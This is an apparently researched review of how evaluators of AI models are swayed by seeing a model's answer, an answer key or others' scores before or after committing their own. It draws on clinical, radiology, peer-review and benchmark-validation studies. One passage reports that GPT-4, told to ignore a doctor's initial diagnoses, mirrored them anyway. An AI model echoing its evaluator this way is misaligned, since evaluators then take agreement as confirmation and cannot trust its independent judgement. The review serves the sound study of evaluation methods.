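Everyone had already rated the product, so the AI-first group had committed too. The summary still moved their ratings by almost a full point, presumably because their first ratings rested on little more than a picture and the seller's description. The people who had read the reviews knew more, so the summary had less to add. If evaluators respond similarly, a carefully worked-out initial answer should protect them better than a quick guess, even though both are recorded before they see the model's answer.

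Participants also tended to underrate the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it moved their rating more than the reviews did in about 28%. This gap is a reason not to rely on evaluators' own reports of whether a model's answer swayed them, although helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same.

### Clinicians with a language model

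The X-ray tool gave only a percentage and a flag for each finding. A language model can also give reasons, so a trial of one with clinicians is closer to how people evaluate models now. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). All used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that the researchers had told to collaborate on diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, with access to ordinary reference works, then pasted their answers into the system and saw its response.

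Physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The commit-first doctors scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI-first doctors scored 85%. The three-point difference between the final scores is compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for committing first to a 7.6-point advantage for seeing the AI first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so the result doesn't show that the order is unimportant.

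The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment. The difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so a doctor who moved closer to its answers would usually have gained marks. We would therefore expect this result if doctors follow the AI more when they see its answer first. It doesn't show whether they understood the AI's reasons or simply adopted its conclusions. With a weaker model, the same tendency could have lowered their scores.

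The commit-first doctors also changed their answers far more often than the commit-first radiologists. The doctors' scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, so they changed their answers in at least 44% of cases. The radiologists made 70 revisions across 320 image readings, so they changed at most 22% of their readings.

How the AI presented its views probably explains some of this. The GPT-4 system set the doctor's diagnoses beside its own, criticised each one, and invited discussion. The doctors also had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise their answers. The veterinary radiologists had only a percentage to weigh against their own reading of the image, and many spent little time on it. An evaluator who reads a model's fluent, detailed argument is in a similar situation to the doctors, so the radiologists' low revision rate may be a poor guide to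 how firmly evaluators hold to an initial answer.

The trial also found evidence that the doctor's answer influenced the model's. In the commit-first group, the model received the doctor's initial answer along with the case, with instructions to ignore it and analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matched sample where the model had gone first. An evaluation project should therefore collect the model's answer without showing it the evaluator's. Otherwise the model may copy the evaluator, who may then take the agreement as confirmation.

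### False findings shown first

None of these trials planted errors, so the AI made relatively few. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, selected cases to include many more errors. Nine radiologists each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. When using the tool, they had to look at its markings before the original images. On half the scans, it had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

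The AI's false marks strongly affected the three least experienced radiologists. At those places, they rated an aneurysm as certainly absent in 19 of 30 judgments without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For the three with moderate experience, the number fell from 18 to 14, a change that could easily be due to chance. The three most experienced gave that rating 19 times in each condition.

Kim and colleagues compared AI-first reading with no AI at all, so their study can't show how many of the novices' errors would have been prevented by making their own reading first. It does give an idea of how much contamination there is to prevent, and in which readers. Before the first session, the researchers showed the radiologists five correct AI findings to build their trust, so some deference was reasonable, as it was in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

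Most of the increases in suspicion occurred at places that the same radiologist had confidently rated as clear when reading without the AI. So an evaluator who would be sure of an answer when working alone may be much less sure after seeing a different one first. Recording an initial answer at least preserves the confident judgment, even if the evaluator later changes it.

Committing first keeps an evaluator's judgment independent of the model, but it also preserves the evaluator's mistakes. Without the AI, the novices found 69% of the real aneurysms, and with it they found all of them. If the project had graded the tool against their unaided readings, it would have counted many of the tool's correct findings as false alarms.

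### When the evaluator's own answer becomes the anchor

Committing first also has a drawback, because people tend to favour their own estimate over equally good advice, which researchers call egocentric discounting. A likely reason is that people know why they chose their own answer but see only the adviser's conclusion. If so, people should resist a model's answer less when it comes with an explanation. The contrast between the doctors and the veterinary radiologists is consistent with this.

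Other pressures also discourage people from changing their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues point to research on the sunk cost effect (reluctance to abandon something one has put effort into) and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's beliefs). They also cite Kirkebøen and colleagues, who found that people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing had led to better outcomes.

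The X-ray study allows a rough estimate of how much its commit-first radiologists lost by standing firm. Measured against the majority view, the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's on 11%. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the share of findings where only the AI was right and *b* the share where only the radiologist was:

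a + b = 11

a − b = 94 − 90 = 4

This gives a = 7.5 and b = 3.5, so the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The estimate is approximate because the percentages are rounded and the researchers chose difficult images. Still, the radiologists changed only 5% of the answers that initially differed from the AI's, which looks like too few. They were also less inclined than the AI-first group to treat a disagreement as a reason for doubt. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for that group, although with so few people this difference is uncertain.

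Evaluators who see the model's answer first tend to accept some wrong answers, which makes the model look better than it is. Committing first may instead make the model look worse than it is, because evaluators may reject some right answers that differ from their own.

The second kind of error becomes more important as models improve. Suppose an evaluator answers 90% of questions correctly, a model answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right on 6% of the questions (0.6 × 0.1), and only the evaluator is right on 36% (0.4 × 0.9), so the evaluator will seldom be wrong to stand firm. If the evaluator is instead right 80% of the time and the model 95%, only the model is right on 19% of the questions, and only the evaluator on 4%. Standing firm is then usually a mistake, and an evaluator who always did so would wrongly fail the model on almost a fifth of the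 test.

Le and colleagues ran two experiments in which online participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for and against each price, but not the prediction. The second group made better decisions. Their answers matched fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, but also slightly fewer of its correct ones.

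### Do reviewers stick to their first scores?

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of whether reviewers are anchored to their first scores. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their scores. Few do. At one large conference in 2016, under 10% of reviews changed in score. The reviewers might be anchored to their first scores, or the replies might simply be unconvincing, and ordinary conference data can't show which.

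To separate them, the researchers invented a paper about a tool for spotting untrustworthy products online and recruited 108 people to review it. All had or were studying for a doctorate and had recently published in a field related to computer science. Half saw the main results in an animated chart, which showed a measure rising from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the measure reached only 2.23.

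After the second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the working chart and could revise their scores. Because the fault had nothing to do with the paper's authors, reviewers had no reason to hold it against them. Unanchored reviewers should therefore have ended up with the same scores, on average, as those who had seen the working chart from the start.

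| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | After seeing the working chart | Working chart throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores didn't differ significantly from those of the people who had seen the working chart from the start. The gap closed completely for the quality of the evidence and by about three-quarters for the overall score.

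Liu and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the frozen-chart group, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. For the quality of the evidence, the probability was 0.64 before revision and 0.49 afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.59). The later interval excludes 0.64, so the reviewers did move away from their first scores.

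For the overall score, the measure was 0.59 before revision and 0.50 afterwards, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.61. That interval is consistent with no anchoring, but also with a remaining gap as large as the original one. The trial had limited power to detect partial anchoring because the frozen chart had lowered the overall scores only modestly and reviewers varied more than the researchers had expected. Considerable anchoring remains possible on the kind of broad rating that evaluators often give.

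The less confident reviewers may have been more anchored. The 13 who reported low confidence finished with an average overall score of 5.62, compared with 6.15 for the 13 low-confidence reviewers who had seen the working chart throughout. Among confident reviewers, both groups averaged 6.00. The comparison was exploratory, and the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern is the opposite of what one might expect if people who are sure of their first judgment are less willing to change it.

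The trial made it easy for reviewers to change their minds. The new evidence was a number that had clearly improved, and the experimenter had told them that their first scores were based on a faulty page. Nobody had to admit a mistake of their own or defend a position in front of colleagues. The trial is good evidence that people can revise a recorded score when the facts behind it clearly change. It is harder for an evaluator who has spent hours on a solution and then sees a different one from the model, because accepting the model's answer may mean admitting that their own was wrong.

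None of these trials tests whether evaluators also mark down correct solutions that differ from their own, as Joe Kileel may have done in the First Proof project. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning experts to solve a problem before grading or to grade straight away, then giving both groups the same mix of standard solutions, correct but unusual ones, and subtly flawed ones. If solving first helped experts find the flaws but also lowered their marks for correct, unusual solutions, a project could use the results to estimate the size of both effects in a commit-first procedure.

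## What changes once the correct answer is revealed

Evaluators know that a model's answer may be wrong, but an answer key is presented as correct. Many projects check their test questions with a version of the commit-then-compare protocol that uses the key instead of a model's answer. A validator answers the question, sees the key, and then judges whether the key is correct. Research on hindsight bias gives some idea of how seeing the key affects that judgment.

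### Two experiments on hindsight

Psychologists measure hindsight bias in two main ways, as Roese and Vohs explain in their review *Hindsight Bias* (2012). In a hypothetical design, people who know how something turned out say what they would have predicted without that knowledge, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who never learned the outcome. In a memory design, people make a prediction, learn the outcome and then try to recall what they predicted.

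Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments that became the model for the hypothetical design. In the first, students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving a different "true" outcome to each group, so three of the four read something false.

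In one run of the Gurkha problem, students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Compared with the uninformed group, students who read of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, and those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it slightly less.

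Some of this could be learning, as Fischhoff acknowledges, because an outcome is evidence about the forces that produced it. That explanation doesn't cover the second experiment, in which 80 students read an outcome and were told to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than the uninformed group's, and this gap was not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Validators face a similar task when they judge whether a question is fair to somebody who hasn't seen the answer key.

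Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) used the memory design in *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their estimates, from memory or by working out what they would have said. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

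About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% when the two tasks were two weeks apart and 84% when they were several months apart. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% showed the expected tendency to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, students remembered an original estimate of 30% as about 65% if they believed the event had happened and about 26% if they believed it hadn't.

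Making a prediction beforehand seemed to give little protection. Some students had not made one, and had to say what they would have predicted before the trip. Their answers leaned towards the known outcome about as often as those of students who had committed to a prediction, although this comparison was less precise.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when two groups are the same size. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability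 than about 65% of people who don't.

Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for a fact such as the distance between two cities. Most AI test questions are more like these than like stories about wars, so the average effects may understate the problem for validators.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments. The successful attempt, which repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures are some evidence against the effect, but the rest of the literature far outweighs them.

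### How people reconstruct an earlier answer

Fischhoff and Beyth attribute the memory errors to anchoring on the person's present view. On this account, a validator who initially gave option C a 30% chance, then learned that C was correct, would tend to remember giving it a higher chance.

1. The validator works out why C is correct. Facts that fit C come to mind more easily, and on the evidence in the question C now seems, say, 80% likely.
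2. When somebody asks for the earlier estimate, the validator can't retrieve the number.
3. The validator therefore starts from the present 80% and adjusts downwards to allow for what they didn't know at the time.
4. The adjustment stops too soon, perhaps at 55%, and the validator reports this as the earlier estimate.

People may instead try to recover their earlier state of mind and judge the question again from there. Fischhoff and Beyth expect the same result, because people can't fully leave their present state of mind.

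The first step matters most for evaluation. Roese and Vohs call it knowledge updating, in which new information strengthens whatever in memory agrees with it and leaves the rest inactive. They conclude that it contributes more to hindsight bias than failing to retrieve the old answer does. A validator who has the old answer in writing can skip the last three steps but still goes through knowledge updating.

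### What a written record corrects

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three effects. People may misremember what they said, think the outcome was inevitable, or think they could have foreseen it. Experiments by Nestler and colleagues suggest that these effects can occur separately, though Roese and Vohs describe the evidence as sparse. The table applies the three effects to a validator who chose B on a question whose correct answer is C.

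| Effect | What the validator may think | What the recorded answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Misremembering | "I had more or less settled on C" | The validator chose B |
| Inevitability | "It could only have been C" | Not whether the question also supported B |
| Foreseeability | "I knew enough to get C" | Not whether the validator could have worked it out |

A written record therefore corrects only the misremembering. The validator can accept that they chose B and still feel that it was a silly slip on an easy question. Fischhoff's second experiment supports this. The students had never made a prediction, so they had nothing to misremember, yet asking them to ignore the outcome reduced the bias only slightly.

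A fuller record can help with the other two effects. If validators also write down their confidence, their reasons and any other option they think defensible, they can later see how the question looked to them before they knew the answer. The forecasts of difficulty in the second First Proof round served a similar purpose. But the notes are only evidence of that earlier view, and a validator who now finds C obvious may dismiss them as confused.

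### Giving reasons for other answers

Another remedy is to have people explain how a different outcome could have happened. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses and learned which was correct. Physicians who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

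Asking people for too many explanations of alternative outcomes can backfire. In several studies, people who had to produce ten showed more bias than people who had to produce two. Ten are hard to think of, and people apparently take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for two or three at most.

Imagining a different outcome tends to increase hindsight bias when it also gives the validator a neat explanation for the answer key, as in "I would have chosen C if I had noticed the low sodium." It would be better to ask the validator for the strongest case for B based on the facts in the question.

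Roese and Vohs call this strategy consistently effective, whereas Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not report smaller effects. Guilbault and colleagues pooled different remedies, so their comparison may hide one that works, but it would be unwise to rely on this one alone. It is at least easy to try with multiple-choice questions, because the wrong options already provide alternatives.

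### GPQA: when experts say they made a mistake

GPQA is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions that specialists wrote to test AI systems. Other specialists in the same field answered each question, then saw the answer key with the writer's explanation, and said whether they agreed or had made a mistake.

On the full set of questions that the project collected, the validators chose the key's answer 65% of the time. The project team then read what they had written about the other 35%. In a quarter of those cases, the validator had explicitly admitted or described a mistake. Counting these as agreement with the key gives

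65% + (0.25 × 35%) ≈ 74%

The adjustment has a good purpose. Experts get hard questions wrong, so the 65% understates how many of the keys are correct. If an expert finds an arithmetic slip in their own working, there is no reason to count that question against the key.

Hindsight bias could still make 74% too high. The validators saw an explanation along with the correct answer, and Roese and Vohs report that the more coherent an explanation is, the more inevitable an outcome seems. A surprising answer also produces more bias once people find an explanation that makes sense of it. An expert who had a defensible reason for choosing B may read a fluent argument for C and decide that B was an oversight. If a third of the admitted mistakes were like this, the adjusted figure should be about 71%.

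The 74% figure could also be too low, because some experts who were wrong may not have said so. The 65% still includes lucky guesses, since the team reconsidered only the answers that differed from the key.

Because the team counted only explicit admissions, the figure is more trustworthy than one based on whether the validators ended up agreeing with the key. The most useful admissions are specific enough for others to check, such as an expert writing that they used the wrong sign in an equation. When an expert writes only that the explanation is convincing, nobody else can tell whether they found a mistake in their own work or simply changed their mind.

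### MedQA: agreement before and after the key

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) compared physicians' answers before and after the physicians saw the correct ones. The researchers were testing Med-Gemini, a family of medical models from Google, on MedQA, whose 1,273 test questions imitate the US medical licensing exam. They recruited 18 American primary care physicians to check the questions, at least three for each.

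The physicians first chose one or more of the four options and said whether the question referred to anything missing, such as a figure. Saab and colleagues then showed them the official answer and asked whether their own answer had changed and, if so, to what. The researchers asked about missing material first so that the official answer could not bias the reply. To identify mistakes in the official answers, they wanted the physicians to see each one and decide whether to reject it.

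Before the correct answer was revealed, two physicians' answers to the same question overlapped by about 50% on average. Afterwards, they overlapped by about 75%. On questions the model had got wrong, the overlap rose from about 36% to about 54%.

The rise in agreement doesn't show that the keys were correct. Three people who see the same key will agree more often if they all move towards it, even if it is wrong. A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the answers that initially differed from the key changed to match it. It assumes that each physician gives one answer, has the same chance of matching the key on every question, and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. Two physicians would then agree about half the time if each matched the key on 68% of questions, and about three-quarters of the time if each matched it on 86%.

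Many of those changes were probably right. The questions cover many specialties, and the physicians weren't told to look anything up and spent about four minutes on each question. The exam writers presumably took more care over the key. But a physician who accepts the key because exam keys are usually right has not checked it.

This affects the count of faulty keys, because Saab and colleagues treated a rating as evidence of an error only if the physician's answer after the reveal left out the key's option. On average, 2.9% of questions met this test with all three raters in agreement. A physician could also avoid rejecting the key by adding its option to their own. Some seem to have done so, since the average number of options chosen rose from 1.07 before physicians saw the key to 1.12 afterward, excluding questions with missing information or apparent errors.

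The true share of faulty keys could therefore be higher than 2.9%. Using the initial answers instead would flag far too many keys, since every mistake by a physician would count as a possible mistake in the key. Fischhoff's experiment suggests a further test, in which some physicians would see a false key. The share who accepted it would show how often a key's authority alone can lead physicians to accept a wrong answer.

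Med-Gemini's measured accuracy depended on the voting rule used to exclude questions. It was 91.1% on all the questions and 91.8% after the researchers removed those that the raters unanimously found faulty or incomplete. Removing questions by majority vote instead raised it to 92.9% but discarded up to a fifth of the test.

### Tampered ML: two readings of a 93% agreement

In *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues test whether AI models can spot a flawed experiment. Each item pairs a proposal based on a published machine-learning paper with an almost identical version containing a flaw inserted by a language model. The original is the right answer, provided the flaw is real and makes the experiment worse.

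Ninety-two people with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs of proposals, with one reviewer per pair. They knew that one proposal in each pair contained an inserted flaw, but not which one. They chose the sounder design, or said the comparison was unclear, and gave their reasons. The researchers then revealed which proposal was the original and described the flaw, and the reviewer judged the pair valid, ambiguous or invalid.

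| Choice before the reveal | Items | Judged valid after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 123 | 114 (93%) |
| Tampered version | 73 | 46 (63%) |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) |

None of the 17 items that validators judged invalid came from the group that had chosen the original.

Ebadian and colleagues see a blind choice of the original as further evidence that the label is correct. On this reading, the quality of the item explains both the blind choice and the judgment after the reveal. If the flaw is serious, the validator notices it, chooses the original and later confirms that the flaw is real. If the change is harmless, the validator may prefer the tampered version for good reasons and stand by them after the reveal. In most of the rejected or ambiguous cases, validators agreed that the method had changed but not that it had clearly become worse.

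But the first choice may also have influenced the verdict. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who learned they had guessed correctly were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and found the judgment easy. A validator who learns that they picked the original may likewise decide that the flaw was obvious. One who picked the tampered version has a motive to call the comparison unfair, since people who feel responsible for a failure tend to say that nobody could have foreseen it.

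If all 73 validators who chose the tampered version were guessing, about as many others should have guessed and picked the original by luck, which leaves 50 who recognised the flaw. If the first choice had no effect on the verdict, the lucky guessers should have judged 63% of their items valid, as the unlucky ones did. Even if the other 50 judged every item valid, the total among those who chose the original would be 96 of 123, or 78%, but the actual figure was 93%.

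So either the first choice influenced the verdict, or many of the 73 were not guessing. If the 27 who withheld a "valid" verdict had sound reasons for preferring the tampered version, there would be fewer lucky guessers to account for, and the quality of the items could explain the whole pattern. One validator per item is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A second would help, because if one validator's blind choice predicted the other's verdict as well as it predicted their own, the first choice probably wouldn't be influencing the verdict much.

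The reveal itself may have influenced validators. They judged 166 items valid, including 52 for which they had not chosen the original. They may have learned from the description of the flaw, or it may have made a debatable objection seem decisive. Validators also had to judge whether a reviewer with full context would pick correctly, which is close to the question in Fischhoff's third experiment. People who have just read a description of the flaw will probably overestimate how many others would find it.

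The choices validators made before the reveal are better evidence on that point. They picked the original in 59% of the pairs, but Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of human ability, because they deliberately included many items that the best models had failed. Their estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid adjusts for that selection but relies on the validators' final verdicts. It would be too high if validators gave in to the official answer, and too low if they defended a wrong first choice.

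## Scores already given in peer review and exam marking

Unlike an answer key, which is supposed to be correct, another reviewer's score is only a second opinion. Grant reviewers and exam markers often see such opinions at work. Researchers have used both settings to measure how much experts change their scores when the main new information is someone else's opinion.

### Invented scores in a grant competition

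*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, describes a field experiment in a real competition for medical research ideas. In it, 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools reviewed 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Each proposal had about nine reviewers, most of whom reviewed only that one. They scored it online for qualities such as feasibility and impact, then gave it an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

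After recording these scores, most reviewers saw them beside a range, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented this range, which always lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own overall score. Reviewers could then change their scores. In 30 control reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again and could also change them.

Reviewers changed their overall score in 47.1% of the reviews where they saw invented scores, and in none of the control reviews. All but one of the changes were towards the invented scores, and about 87% were by one point. The organisers chose the winners from the initial scores, so the invented scores didn't affect anyone's funding.

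The midpoint of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score. The average score change was about half a point, including reviews that stayed the same, so the weight of advice was roughly 0.2. These experts gave the advice about as much weight as the students did in many judge-advisor experiments, although the whole-number scale prevented them from changing a score by less than one point.

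Genuine scores would have been harder to interpret. If three colleagues mark a proposal down and a reviewer then does the same, the colleagues may have influenced the reviewer, or the reviewer may have noticed the same weakness on reflection. The invented scores contained no information about the proposal, which rules out the second explanation. The control reviews also make it unlikely that people changed their scores just because a form gave them the option. Reviewers were anonymous to one another, so they had little reason to conform to keep up appearances.

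### A sensible response to false information

The experiment shows that seeing the scores caused the changes, but not that the reviewers were being unreasonable. Teplitskiy and colleagues work out how an ideal reviewer would combine two opinions. Let R be the variance of the reviewer's own error, O the variance of the error in the other opinion, and C their covariance, which is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction. The best weight on the other opinion is

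(R − C) / (R + O − 2C)

When the errors are unrelated, C is zero and this reduces to the earlier formula for independent judges. When the two opinions are equally good, the weight is one-half however strongly their errors are correlated. But correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of the error variance, compared with half when the errors are unrelated.

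By this standard the reviewers moved too little, since they believed several colleagues disagreed with them in the same direction. They also had good reason to doubt their own scores, which were 1.3 points from the average of the other genuine scores for the same proposal. But the information was false, so every change was an error from the funder's point of view. The 47% measures how open reviewers were to influence. How much of that openness would be contamination in ordinary reviewing depends on how accurate other reviewers' scores usually are, which Teplitskiy and colleagues couldn't assess because they had no independent measure of a proposal's quality.

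Women were about 12 percentage points more likely than men to change a score, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers were about 26 points less likely to do so than the less-cited half. But men's initial scores were no closer to the consensus than women's, and highly cited reviewers' were no closer than others', so keeping a score was not a sign that it was right. If a project averages its evaluators' revised scores, those who revise least will have more influence on the result, whether or not they are better judges.

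Small changes in scores can also change who wins a close competition. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of the six winners they counted would still have won under the revised scores (the competition made twelve awards in all). The disruption would probably be smaller with real colleagues' scores, because real colleagues would agree to some extent about which proposals were best, and the invented scores reflected no such agreement. Reviewers who had given a 7 or 8 could also be shown only lower scores, which pulled down the leading proposals in particular.

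### Bad news and good news

Reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24%. Teplitskiy and colleagues think this could favour cautious proposals, because risky ideas tend to get both very high and very low scores, and reviewers are less likely to change the low ones.

The comparison is weakened because only reviewers with middling scores, from 3 to 6, had an equal chance of seeing higher or lower ones. These reviewers changed their scores about equally often in the two directions (50.0% and 47.9%). People who give a 1 may differ from people who give an 8, and the scores may rest on different kinds of evidence. A reviewer who gives a 1 may have found that the necessary data doesn't exist, and a colleague's high score doesn't provide that data. An 8 often means that the reviewer found no serious flaw, so a colleague's low score is a reason to look again.

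Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested the asymmetry further in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, which combined data from the first competition with data from a second. In the second competition, 92 evaluators scored 50 proposals about the microbiome from 1 to 9, and the awards were worth up to $50,000. After recording their scores, almost all the evaluators saw an invented range of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, which the researchers assigned regardless of the evaluator's own score. Some evaluators therefore saw a range that included their own score, and they hardly changed it.

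Compared with that neutral case, seeing lower scores reduced an evaluator's score by 0.76 points, and seeing higher ones raised it by 0.45. These figures come from both competitions and include the extreme scores. Among middling scores, the reduction was 0.63 and the increase 0.56, a gap within the ordinary uncertainty of such figures. The gap widened to 0.66 against 0.50 when Lane and colleagues compared evaluators who had given the same initial score. Lower scores probably did influence evaluators more than higher ones, but how much more is uncertain.

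In the new competition, evaluators also explained why they had or hadn't changed their scores. After seeing lower scores, they wrote about the merits of the proposal in 85% of comments, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after neutral ones. One evaluator cut a proposal's score from 5 to 3 after seeing a range of 1–3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria, which could confound their results.

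That objection may well be correct, but the evaluator raised it after seeing a number unrelated to the proposal, and might not have raised it after seeing a 7–9. Evaluators seem to have searched more closely for faults in proposals that happened to draw low numbers. An evaluator can therefore give a sound reason for a new score even though the number they saw determined where they looked. In a model evaluation, reading the evaluators' written justifications would not reveal this influence, because each justification might be valid on its own.

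### AI reviews at three conferences

Computer science conferences have begun to show reviewers AI comments on a large scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, received a review written by an AI system. Each AI review was clearly labeled and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. It listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation.

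In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% disagreed, and the remaining 31% or so were neutral. Yet 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Many of those concerns may have been minor, since respondents also rated AI reviews as more likely than human ones to overemphasise small issues. Or reviewers may have absorbed a point from the AI review without thinking of it as a change of mind.

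The 13.8% and the 47.1% in the grant competition come from situations too different to compare. The AI review gave no score for reviewers to move towards, and people who answer a voluntary survey may not be typical. The larger problem is that reviewers can report only the changes they notice, and they can't know what they would have thought of a paper without reading the AI review. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, people seemed to underestimate how much an AI summary had influenced them, and reviewers may do the same. AAAI-26 had no papers without an AI review for comparison. A conference could measure the effect by withholding the AI review from a random share of papers, or by recording each reviewer's score before showing them the AI review.

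In a trial at another conference, ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues did randomise an AI's involvement. They studied more than 20,000 reviews and gave some reviewers automated feedback on what they had written (summarised in Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The feedback led to longer reviews, which assessors found more informative without knowing which had involved feedback.

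The reviewers had already written their reviews when they saw the AI's feedback, but the AI commented on the review and did not offer a competing verdict on the paper. A reviewer who replaces a vague complaint with a specific one has followed the AI's advice without necessarily changing their opinion of the paper. The 27% is evidence that some reviewers will reopen a finished review when an AI prompts them to, but it doesn't measure how often an AI's opinion would change a score.

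Kim and colleagues ran their own experiment at ICML 2026, where some reviewers had to work without language models and others could use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The researchers randomly moved 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either policy to the ban, and randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had no preference.

The policies made almost no difference to scores. On 940 papers reviewed by both randomised groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.07). The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% to 7% longer.

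Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the result harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. A program that detects AI-written text classified 48% of the randomised reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed the behaviour of only 13 in every 100 reviewers, the difference between those two percentages, the confidence interval would allow for a shift of about half a point among them (0.07 / 0.13). The survey answers suggest a much larger difference in use, in which case the interval would allow only a small shift.

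A model could also make reviewers kinder to some papers and harsher to others, changing their ranking without changing the mean score. The overall spread of scores was nearly identical under the two policies, so there is no sign of a large effect, but neither comparison rules out such reordering.

| Setting | What researchers randomised | Does it test exposure after commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant competition (Teplitskiy and colleagues) | Whether reviewers saw invented scores, and the direction for middling scores | Yes |
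| AAAI-26 | Nothing | No, because every paper had an AI review |
| ICLR 2025 | Whether reviewers received AI feedback | Partly, because the feedback concerned the review and not the paper |
| ICML 2026 | Which policy on language models applied | No, because reviewers did not have to commit first or see an AI verdict |

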